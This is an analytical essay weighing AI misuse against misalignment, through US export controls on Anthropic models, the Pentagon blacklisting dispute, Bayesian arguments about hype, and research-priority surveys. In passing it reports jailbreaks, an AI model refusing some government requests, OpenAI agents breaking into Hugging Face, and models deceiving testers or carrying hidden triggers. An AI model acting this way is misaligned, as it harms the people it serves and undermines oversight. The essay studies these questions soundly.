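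Lutnick told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". There is a good reason for this: testers can check whether a model writes a working exploit but can't yet check what goals a far more capable model would have. The choice still favours misuse over misalignment. Lutnick also asked the centre to look for backdoors and "covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' AI systems, and to protect American technology from burdensome foreign regulation.

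Carvao (2025) thought the new name marked a shift from public accountability and long-term risk to speed and competitiveness. Chris MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, instead described the institute as continuing its "core mission under a new name". Both could be right, because scientists can run the same tests for a government that wants something different from the results. The charge of self-interest is better supported in the United States than in Britain, because Lutnick made defending American companies one of the centre's duties.

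### The June 2026 export order

A year later, on 12 June 2026, Lutnick's department ordered one of those companies, Anthropic, to stop all foreign nationals from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that the two are the same underlying model. The public could use Fable 5, which had extra safeguards, while Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a smaller group. The law firm knew of no earlier case in which the United States had used export controls on a particular frontier model.

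According to DW, the government acted because it had identified vulnerabilities that could let people misuse the technology. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no details but that officials seemed worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic wrote that the technique had revealed only a few minor flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. The company disabled both models for every customer to ensure it complied.

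Critics had spent the spring accusing Anthropic of exaggerating a danger, and now it had a commercial reason to play one down. Its positions were consistent if Fable's safeguards worked, but that was in dispute. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* reports that nearly 150 security leaders asked the administration to reverse the order. Amazon's chief executive had reportedly helped prompt the order by calling officials, who were also worried about Chinese access to Mythos. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company and had seen Amazon's findings, said they involved prompts for defensive work.

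The order restricted foreigners, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, although a jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal. Its wording may reflect the limits of the law more than anyone's view of who is dangerous. Export controls regulate what foreigners can obtain, so officials who used them had little choice about whom to restrict. The order may therefore be weaker evidence than it seems that officials blame foreigners for the problem.

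The government's treatment of OpenAI is better evidence that something besides hacking skill influenced the restrictions. Later that month, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, its model for security work. It scored 85.6 percent on a test of reproducing known software flaws, compared with 83.8 percent for Mythos 5, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model*. OpenAI received no similar order, and it expanded its partnerships in Europe, Asia and elsewhere. Axios noted reports that personality clashes between Anthropic and the administration had contributed to the restrictions.

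Officials could reply that OpenAI limited its model to vetted users while anyone could use Fable. That would explain the order against Fable but not the one against Mythos 5, which Anthropic had also restricted. Specific evidence that Chinese users had obtained Mythos might explain the different treatment, but the government hasn't published any.

The controls lasted less than three weeks. Lutnick withdrew them on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). He kept the power to reimpose them. The quick settlement is consistent both with Anthropic having addressed a real concern and with officials having wanted more influence over the company.

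### The Pentagon as the user

By then Anthropic and the Pentagon had been arguing for months about what the American government itself should be allowed to do with Claude. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the history. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, so Khlaaf and colleagues were right that commercial models were already entering military work. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million.

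That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to fight without human control, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply the government. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products,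 and Hegseth applied the label under two laws.

Using a model against its rules counts as misuse, so whoever writes the rules helps decide whether an official counts as a hostile user. In this dispute, the government wanted the rules removed. If Anthropic had agreed, the government could have used Claude for any legal mass surveillance without breaking the terms, but the people under surveillance would have been no better off.

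The two laws led to two lawsuits with opposite results. On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. The government had first argued that Anthropic might use backdoor access to interfere with its models, but backed away from this once it was clear that Anthropic had no such access. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust a company that had become hostile in the press.

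On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two to one. The majority accepted Hegseth's argument about the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The judges also rejected the claim of retaliation. Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law was not aimed at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

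The government's argument is close to a warning about misalignment, because it concerns a model that might not do what its user wants. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic itself gave Claude's unpredictability as a reason to keep it out of autonomous weapons, so each side used the same weakness to support the outcome it wanted. But if every advanced model is a black box, unpredictability alone can't explain why the Pentagon blacklisted only Anthropic.

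The Pentagon worried more specifically that Anthropic's restrictions would interfere with an operation. Lin found that the contract's limits couldn't do this, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude. A model can still refuse a task because of its training. In 2025, an ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the government to solve the problem. A general has good reason to worry about such refusals, but testing the model in advance would address them more directly than banning the company.

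Lin's best evidence about motive was officials' conduct. Days before Hegseth called Anthropic a danger, he had proposed forcing it to supply Claude. Afterwards, the Pentagon kept negotiating a contract with the company and told it that "we are very close here". Officials would hardly act this way if they feared sabotage, but they might if they wanted a powerful model without restrictions. Their conduct therefore weakens the government's claim about trust more than its claim about reliability.

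The appeals ruling is weaker evidence that the government was sincere, because judges give the Pentagon wide latitude. In April the same court had refused to suspend the designation, citing an "active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the case was still open in November.

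Anthropic says the designation that followed its refusal cost it billions of dollars in business and hurt its reputation before its share sale. A company that cared only about revenue would probably have accepted the Pentagon's terms in February. However, Anthropic may not have expected so severe a response, and refusing may have pleased its staff and some customers. Its objections were also narrow. The Pentagon's version of the usage policy already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, so Anthropic had accepted much of the military use that worries Khlaaf and colleagues.

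The dispute put military AI on front pages, so fear of bioweapons had not displaced it from public attention by 2026. But a supplier and its customer were settling the limits on its use in a contract, as one would expect if the law had the gap that Khlaaf and colleagues described.

### Why hostile users get the attention

Governments employ security agencies to find and stop enemies, and those agencies will look for them whether or not AI poses a greater danger of another kind. Governments can therefore concentrate on hostile users without a hidden motive, and their warnings about terrorists are poor evidence that anyone wants to protect developers or conceal military programmes.

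The British institute's spending also counts against the simplest version of the charge. In July 2025, five months after changing its name, it launched the Alignment Project, which funds outside research on keeping AI systems to their intended aims. A government that wanted to blame AI's dangers entirely on bad users would have little reason to pay for this. But the project doesn't address Khlaaf's complaint, because an army could use even a perfectly aligned model to choose targets.

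In *How to make the best of the most important century?* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, offers a psychological explanation. He contrasts two ways of thinking about advanced AI. In the "competition" frame, the most important question is which country or company gets it first, which encourages a country to speed up and outdo its rivals. In the "caution" frame, the greatest danger is that everyone builds it too fast and loses control of it, or that rival powers use it to fight for dominance. This encourages a country to slow down and cooperate with its rivals.

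On his blog, Cold Takes, Karnofsky fears that people will overrate competition because they get more excited about helping good people beat bad people than about avoiding a disaster that would hurt everyone. He argues that they are also too confident about who the good people are, and that speeding up one's own side is lucrative and exciting, whereas misalignment is abstract and sounds like science fiction. These tendencies can explain a focus on foreign enemies even if officials are honest and have no hidden motive.

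He presents these as his own impressions and offers no data for them. A sceptic can also explain the caution frame psychologically, as Whittaker did when she compared it to ghost stories. Karnofsky has a stake as well, since he is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and later joined the company, as 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* discusses. His warning partly goes against that interest, because he lists support for AI companies with wise leaders as a typical policy of the competition frame, and Anthropic's admirers often defend the company in those terms.

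Karnofsky takes both frames seriously and thinks the choice between them depends partly on how hard alignment turns out to be. He cites an informal survey sent to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI. Respondents' estimates of the chance that misalignment would drastically worsen the future ranged from below 5 percent to above 95 percent.

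## What a motive can show about which risk is larger

When specialists disagree as much as the people in Karnofsky's survey did, readers may be inclined to judge their estimates by who gains from them. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, makes the familiar point that a warning of extinction can also advertise how powerful AI is. Simple probability theory shows how much this advertising value should reduce confidence in the warning, and whether it helps in comparing the risks of misuse and misalignment.

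### How much a warning should change a reader's mind

Bayes' theorem gives the rule for updating a belief on new evidence:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The prior odds are the reader's odds before hearing the warning, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of hearing the warning if the claim is true, divided by the probability of hearing it if the claim is false.

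A reader might think there is a 20 percent chance that a company's new model could escape human control, so the prior odds are 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. The company then warns that the model could escape. The reader assumes the company would give this warning with probability 0.9 if the danger were real and 0.6 if it were not, so the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. The posterior odds are 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375, which is a probability of about 27 percent. Other assumptions about the company give different results.

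| Chance of a warning if the danger is real | Chance of a warning if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Reader's estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 69% |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 27% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 20% |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.67 | 14% |

Critics who make the hype charge are arguing about the second column. If a false warning would badly hurt the company, it would seldom give one, so a warning should make the reader much more worried. If the company would give the warning whether or not it was true, the reader learns nothing from it and stays at 20 percent. A motive argument can therefore give the reader reason to disregard the company's warning completely, but that only returns them to their starting estimate.

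To push the estimate below 20 percent, a critic has to show that the company is more likely to give the warning when it is false than when it is true. This is possible, since a company with a dangerous model might keep quiet for fear of regulators and lawsuits, while a company with an ordinary one might need the publicity. But dismissing the danger because of the company's motive would still be an example of the genetic fallacy unless this effect were enormous. For the reader's estimate to fall below 1 percent, the company would have to be about 25 times as likely to give the warning when it was false as when it was true.

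The same rule applies to reassurance. An executive whose firm publishes open-weight models might say that fears of extinction are overblown whether or not that is true. If so, the reader's estimate should stay at 20 percent. Silence can be more informative. The company in the second row of the table would stay quiet with probability 0.1 if the danger were real and 0.4 if it were not, so its silence should lower the reader's estimate to about 6 percent.

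These probabilities are invented, because nobody has measured how often AI companies give false warnings. People who accuse Anthropic of hype and people who defend it mostly disagree about that rate. Better evidence can make their disagreement less important. For example, the British tests of Mythos Preview would have been very unlikely to come out as they did if the model had been only ordinarily good at hacking, whatever Anthropic hoped to gain.

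### Many speakers with one interest

People often respond to doubts about one speaker by pointing to how many others agree. If three executives independently decide to give warnings, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the reader can multiply the ratios to get about 3.4, which raises the estimate from 20 percent to 46 percent.

But executives who want to impress the same investors do not decide independently whether to warn. If sounding the alarm helps one of them, it probably helps the others. Suppose that once the first has spoken, each of the others would join in with probability 0.95 if the danger were real and 0.9 if it were not. Each extra warning then has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.06, and the two extra warnings together raise the estimate from 27 percent, where the first warning left it, to 29 percent.

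In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an opinion piece for the campaign group Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) treats several people from Anthropic as if they were all saying the same thing. They include Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned that autumn because he feared that AI would wipe out humanity, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company and gave a 10 percent chance that AI would kill everyone within about a decade. Jones calls such predictions self-promotion disguised as self-criticism.

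It is reasonable to count Anthropic's current staff as little more than one speaker, but Coxon gave up his job, which makes it more likely that he believed what he said. He probably still formed his view from much of the same research and many of the same conversations as his former colleagues, so leaving doesn't make him an independent observer of the danger. Jones also complains that Coxon offered little detail and no evidence. That is a better objection than the one about promotion, because it would apply even to a speaker with nothing to gain.

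People can also share a source without sharing an interest. If a hundred professors have all relied on the same system card, their agreement about what the model did adds little evidence beyond the card itself. Agreement is most useful between people who have different sources and would prefer different answers. Hugging Face and OpenAI had conflicting interests in how the break-in of July 2026 looked, and each had its own records, so their agreement that it happened is nearly as strong as evidence from two independent reports.

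The same reasoning applies to critics. Investors who would all lose money if the government licensed AI models share the same motive, so ten of them accusing Anthropic of regulatory capture are not much more persuasive than one.

### Comparing two exaggerated risks

A motive could still affect the ranking of the two risks if it led people to exaggerate one more than the other. Suppose that speakers multiply each true risk by an unknown inflation factor when they report it. Then

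true ratio = reported ratio × (misuse factor ÷ misalignment factor)

where each ratio is the risk from misalignment divided by the risk from misuse. For example, suppose people report a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe from misalignment and a 5 percent chance of one from misuse, so that the reported ratio is 2. Suppose also that each inflation factor could be anything from 1, which means no exaggeration, to 4.

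| Misuse factor | Misalignment factor | True misuse risk | True misalignment risk | True ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% | 10% | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.25% | 2.5% | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 5% | 2.5% | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.25% | 10% | 8 |

The true risk from misalignment could be anywhere from half to eight times the risk from misuse. But when people exaggerate both risks equally, the ranking doesn't change. Someone who shows only that AI companies exaggerate has given no reason to rank either risk above the other. Anthropic warns about hackers, biological weapons and loss of control, and a wish to look powerful would give it a reason to exaggerate all three.

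To reverse the reported order in this example, a critic would have to show that people exaggerate misalignment more than twice as much as misuse. If the two exaggeration factors were independent and each equally likely to take any value between 1 and 4, the order would reverse about one time in nine. But the factors are probably not independent when one person supplies both estimates, because someone who likes to alarm people will probably inflate both. A ratio from one person is therefore more reliable than a ratio that combines a security official's estimate of misuse with an AI researcher's estimate of misalignment.

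Speakers may also understate a risk. OpenAI's defence in *Raine* showed why a developer might avoid predicting misuse that a court could later call foreseeable. If each factor could be as low as a quarter, the true ratio in the example could be anywhere from one-eighth to 32. A range that wide hardly shows which risk is larger, and only evidence about the size of each exaggeration could narrow it, because knowing that everyone involved has a motive doesn't.

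### What medicine has measured

Medical researchers have measured how a financial interest affects published results. Cochrane's 2017 systematic review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, combined 75 papers that compared manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

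Studies sponsored by manufacturers were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the product worked (95 percent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 out of 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 64 out of 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions (1.19 to 1.51). Their conclusions matched their results less often than those of other studies did, which suggests that some of the bias enters when researchers write up their results.

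The usual checks on a study's methods did not explain the difference. Sponsored studies even did better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received the treatment. A reader could therefore find nothing wrong with a sponsored study's methods and still have a reason to discount its result. That supports critics who distrust an AI company's research even when they cannot point to a mistake in it. But a ratio of 1.27 is modest and would be a poor reason to ignore sponsored research. Some of the difference might also arise because manufacturers pay to test the products they expect to succeed.

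The figure of 1.27 measures how much more often sponsored studies were favourable. An inflation factor for AI companies would have to measure how much larger a reported risk is than the true one, so 1.27 can't be used for it. Nineteen of the papers examined the size of the reported effects, but they reported their data too differently for Cochrane to combine them.

The direction of the bias is a bigger problem. A drug company wants its product to look effective and safe, so it has reason to play down harms. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* reports that an earlier edition of the Cochrane review, based on 48 papers, found that sponsored studies were less likely to find harms. The 2017 edition was inconclusive. Sponsored studies had favourable results on harms 1.37 times as often as other studies, but the confidence interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93, and the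 estimate came from only four papers of very low quality. If AI companies behaved like drug companies, they would understate the dangers of their products, and readers should assume those dangers are greater than the companies say.

Critics can answer that a model's danger is part of its appeal to customers. A model that can break into a bank's computers is also a very good programmer, so a warning about its skill resembles a drug company's claim that a drug works. This answer fits warnings about misuse best, because they concern a model that does what its user asks. A warning about misalignment also implies skill, but it implies that the product might disobey the customer too, which is closer to reporting a side effect. That would suggest that companies exaggerate the risk of misuse more than the risk of misalignment, the opposite of what most critics of extinction talk believe. The argument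 is speculative, though, and fear of lawsuits over foreseeable misuse gives companies a reason to play down that risk.

Medicine also has thousands of finished trials to compare. Nobody can check sponsored and independent forecasts of an AI catastrophe against a record of past ones. Researchers could ask whether employees of AI companies give higher risk estimates than academics, but a difference wouldn't prove bias. People who fear AI may join a company like Anthropic because of that fear, and its employees may know things that academics don't.

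### The reply that motives are irrelevant

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think arguing about executives' motives is mostly a distraction. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a machine far more intelligent than people would probably pursue ends that nobody intended and would kill everyone. In the book's online supplement, on a page titled *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, they write that questions about what executives are plotting "don't bear on the facts about how smart machines would behave". A danger may be real or imaginary whether or not talking about it is profitable.

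Yudkowsky and Soares accuse some AI executives of saying different things to different audiences, and give Altman as an example. When he addressed Congress in 2023, he left out his 2015 warning about superhuman machines and instead listed concerns such as privacy, disinformation and cybersecurity. They take this as a sign that companies often play down the danger. It isn't a strong example, because Altman signed the extinction statement the same month. But it does suggest that he adjusts his message to his audience, which is a reason to give less weight to both his warnings and his reassurances.

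Yudkowsky and Soares also point to people with no company to promote, including themselves. They say they warned against racing to build smarter-than-human AI years before today's leading companies existed, told Altman and Elon Musk before the two co-founded OpenAI that the idea seemed foolish, and advised Amodei against his plans to build ever larger models. More recently, the late Pope has expressed worry, as has Lina Khan, who as chair of the Federal Trade Commission in 2023 put the chance that AI will kill everyone at perhaps 15 percent. But a Pope or a regulator has probably relied on other people's expertise, so these endorsements add less evidence than their variety suggests. Yudkowsky and Soares also have a stake, because they are selling a book and campaigning to stop the race it describes.

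Their central point is correct, and it is most useful to readers who can assess the argument directly. A reader can check a proof without knowing the mathematician's salary. Much of their case is similar, because it reasons from general claims about goals and intelligence that anyone patient enough can examine. Once readers understand those steps and know the main objections, learning that the person who made the argument was rich or insincere should change their assessment very little. A speaker's interests still matter for readers who can't follow the argument.

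Even an expert needs evidence to estimate how large the risk is, and AI companies own much of that evidence. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, list what only the developers can see: records of how users interact with models, reports of safety incidents, the data and methods used to adjust a model's behaviour, and the results of internal tests. They conclude that outsiders can hardly verify the companies' claims about safety.

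A company's motives can affect what the public learns about its model, though they don't change how the model behaves. Suppose a developer announces that its model tried to deceive its testers three times. That is frightening if the developer ran three tests, but it means much less if the developer ran three thousand and published only the worst. A company that wanted to seem safe could instead publish three tests that the model passed. Even if each published result were accurate, readers would still need to know why the company chose it.

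Outside evaluators can reduce this problem but not remove it. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to other private information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considers an improvement on earlier arrangements. But they could remove private information from it, and any company could withdraw before approving such information without METR disclosing the withdrawal. Readers therefore cannot know whether another company took part and then withdrew.

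METR also admits that it depends on good relations with the companies and that this affected some of its decisions. It set a fairly high bar for objecting when a company wanted to remove something. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions. METR stands by those conclusions, and its openness about the terms is a reason to trust it. But the terms still gave the companies some control over what an independent check could reveal.

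A dispute in October 2026 concerned the same kind of access. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that one of the three, Tomek Korbak, said the company told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR. Korbak replied that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI said that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing what Korbak sent. Either way, other employees may now be more cautious about what they tell evaluators, so the public may learn less.

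### What companies choose to study

A company's interests can affect the evidence before anyone decides whether to publish it, because the company also chooses which questions its researchers investigate. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorts 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 by kind of research, then considers whether each kind would improve a company's reputation, help it satisfy regulators or make its products more useful.

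The largest category, 39 percent of the papers, was about improving how models learn from human feedback. Developers first used this technique for safety, but it also makes chatbots much more helpful, so a company would want it even if it had no interest in preventing catastrophe. Another 24 percent were about explaining what happens inside a model. Only 4 percent were about whether AI systems seek power, which is central to the fear of an AI takeover. For one paper, researchers created a badly behaved model to study it, and no papers were about how to safely use a model that might be working against its developer.

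Delaney and colleagues think companies have little commercial reason to study power-seeking. The danger is mostly in the future, so the work does little for a company's reputation now, and some ways of preventing power-seeking could make AI agents less useful. They think companies do have good reasons to design their own safety tests, but may prefer tests that their models can pass. Paying outsiders to design the tests doesn't fully solve this, because a company may hire whoever writes the easiest ones.

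This survey is now old, and it left out unpublished work. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety paper includes a plan for treating a model like an untrusted insider, a subject on which Delaney and colleagues had found nothing. But their figures still count against a simple version of the hype charge. The companies published few papers on power-seeking, which would have been an easy way to frighten people about a takeover if that had been their main aim.

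Strauss and colleagues examined a larger set of 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, published up to March 2025 by five companies and six American universities. They found that companies increasingly focused on aligning and testing models before release and neglected what happened once people were using them. Only 4 percent of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as misinformation, persuasion, medical use and copyright.

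Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, since research on harm from a product already on sale could hurt sales or help someone sue. But the universities did little better, at 6 percent, although they had no product to protect. A lack of access to company data may explain some of that, which would fit Strauss and colleagues' argument for more disclosure. They have interests too, because they work on a project that promotes disclosure and one of them, Tim O'Reilly, founded a publishing company that could benefit from more attention to copyright.

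Strauss and colleagues found that when companies did disclose risks from products in use, they focused "almost exclusively" on malicious use. Counting the companies' research papers would suggest that they worried most about alignment, and reading their disclosures would suggest that they worried most about misuse, but neither shows which risk is larger. A company can find misuse by looking for suspicious accounts, and then announce that it has banned them. To find misalignment, it has to investigate its own model, and it may then have to announce its own failure, as OpenAI did in 2026. Even if the two kinds of incident were equally common, the public would probably hear about misuse more often.

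### One catastrophe, two labels

Even if companies published everything and nobody exaggerated, people could still disagree about which risk was larger, because some catastrophes fit both labels. Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, gives the example of Bob, who is deciding whether to use an AI system to plan his business strategy, which would make his business thrive. He suspects that if enough people use such systems, the machines will control everything within a few hundred years, but he goes ahead, much as businesses buy petrol vehicles despite climate change. Eventually, the AI systems devote all the resources in the universe to keeping many twenty-first-century businesses nominally successful.

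Grace calls a bad outcome misuse if the people involved wanted it, misalignment if the AI wanted it and its creators did not, and an accident if it happened through error and those in power did not want it. Bob's story has some of each. Bob knowingly chose the outcome because he cared more about his business than about the distant future, the AI systems had strange aims, and the legislators who left the decision to Bob may have made a mistake. Grace thinks an economy could easily destroy the future in this way, because both Bob and the machines get what they want at everyone else's expense.

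Whether Bob's story counts as misuse or misalignment depends partly on the definition of misuse. If misuse requires someone who intends harm or breaks the developer's rules, Bob isn't misusing anything, and his story is a case of misalignment. If knowingly accepting a terrible outcome is enough, he is misusing the AI. Both definitions are reasonable, and analysts who chose different ones would classify the whole catastrophe differently.

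How an analyst classifies mixed cases can change a ranking as much as exaggeration can, without the analyst saying anything false. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 2 percent chance of a catastrophe that is clearly misuse, a 2 percent chance of one that is clearly misalignment, and a 6 percent chance of a mixed case like Bob's. Misalignment is four times as large a risk as misuse if the analyst counts the mixed cases as misalignment, and a quarter as large if the analyst counts them as misuse. The total is 10 percent either way.

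How much this matters depends on how common the mixed cases are. Krueger thinks the large majority of AI extinction risk is "structural", like climate change, and so doesn't fit well under either misuse or misalignment. If that is right, people who compare pure misuse with pure misalignment are arguing about the smaller part of the risk.

Some readers of Krueger's post defended the distinction. Steven Byrnes wanted to be able to say whether the people who switched on an AI wanted the disaster that followed. He found that newcomers assume he is talking about villains even after he has repeatedly told them otherwise, because a machine with its own aims sounds like science fiction. Rob Bensinger offered a rule for some mixed cases. If a would-be dictator builds an AI and loses control of it, the result counts as an accident, because what the dictator wanted no longer matters.

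Bensinger's rule makes sense for the dictator, who fails to get what he wanted, but it doesn't settle Bob's case, because Bob gets the thriving business he asked for. Byrnes also conceded that some disasters fit neither label. Two countries might each use an AI to win a war, and the AIs might wipe out humanity in the crossfire while following their orders. Byrnes agreed with Krueger that "accident versus misuse" is a poor way to divide extinction risk, but he still thought it useful to ask whether an AI was doing what its designers intended.

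Richard Ngo proposed dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. In the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, which drew on research at OpenAI, Ngo argued that the two will look more alike as AI systems become agents. A person who misuses an agent will tell it to do something harmful by itself. From then on, it will behave much like an agent that chose the harmful aim itself, so the two cases differ only at "the very first bit".

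Many of the safeguards would then be the same. A developer that monitors its users for signs of crime can use many of the same tools to monitor its models. Checking whether an enemy has planted a secret trigger in a model is similar to checking whether the model will change its behaviour on its own when it has an opportunity. A jailbreak is technically similar to a hidden message from one AI that makes another misbehave.

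Ngo thinks the word "misuse" also hides differences that matter to governments. People usually worry that terrorists will use an open-weight model to make a biological weapon, and conclude that developers should keep such models closed. But states have built some of the worst biological weapons, and a state will have powerful AI whether or not anyone publishes a model. Someone who worries mainly about states might therefore want developers to release more open models, to help everyone else defend themselves.

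Ngo would instead talk about "misaligned coalitions", groups of people and AI systems that try to seize power illegitimately. Outsiders often wouldn't need to know whether the people or the machines were in charge. Ngo thinks it is more useful to ask whether the coalition is small, like a terrorist group, or large, like a company or an army. People who fear small coalitions will worry about AI spreading too widely, and people who fear large ones will worry about too few people controlling it.

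The proposal works well for agents that are already doing harm, since a company under attack needs to stop them whoever gave the order. It works less well before and after an attack. A developer can prevent some misuse by checking who its customers are, but that would not have stopped OpenAI's own agents from breaking into Hugging Face. After an attack, a court needs to know whether a user requested it. The "very first bit" may be a small part of what happens, but it determines whom the police arrest and whether the developer has to retrain the model. Ngo's coalitions also leave out Bob, who isn't trying to seize power.
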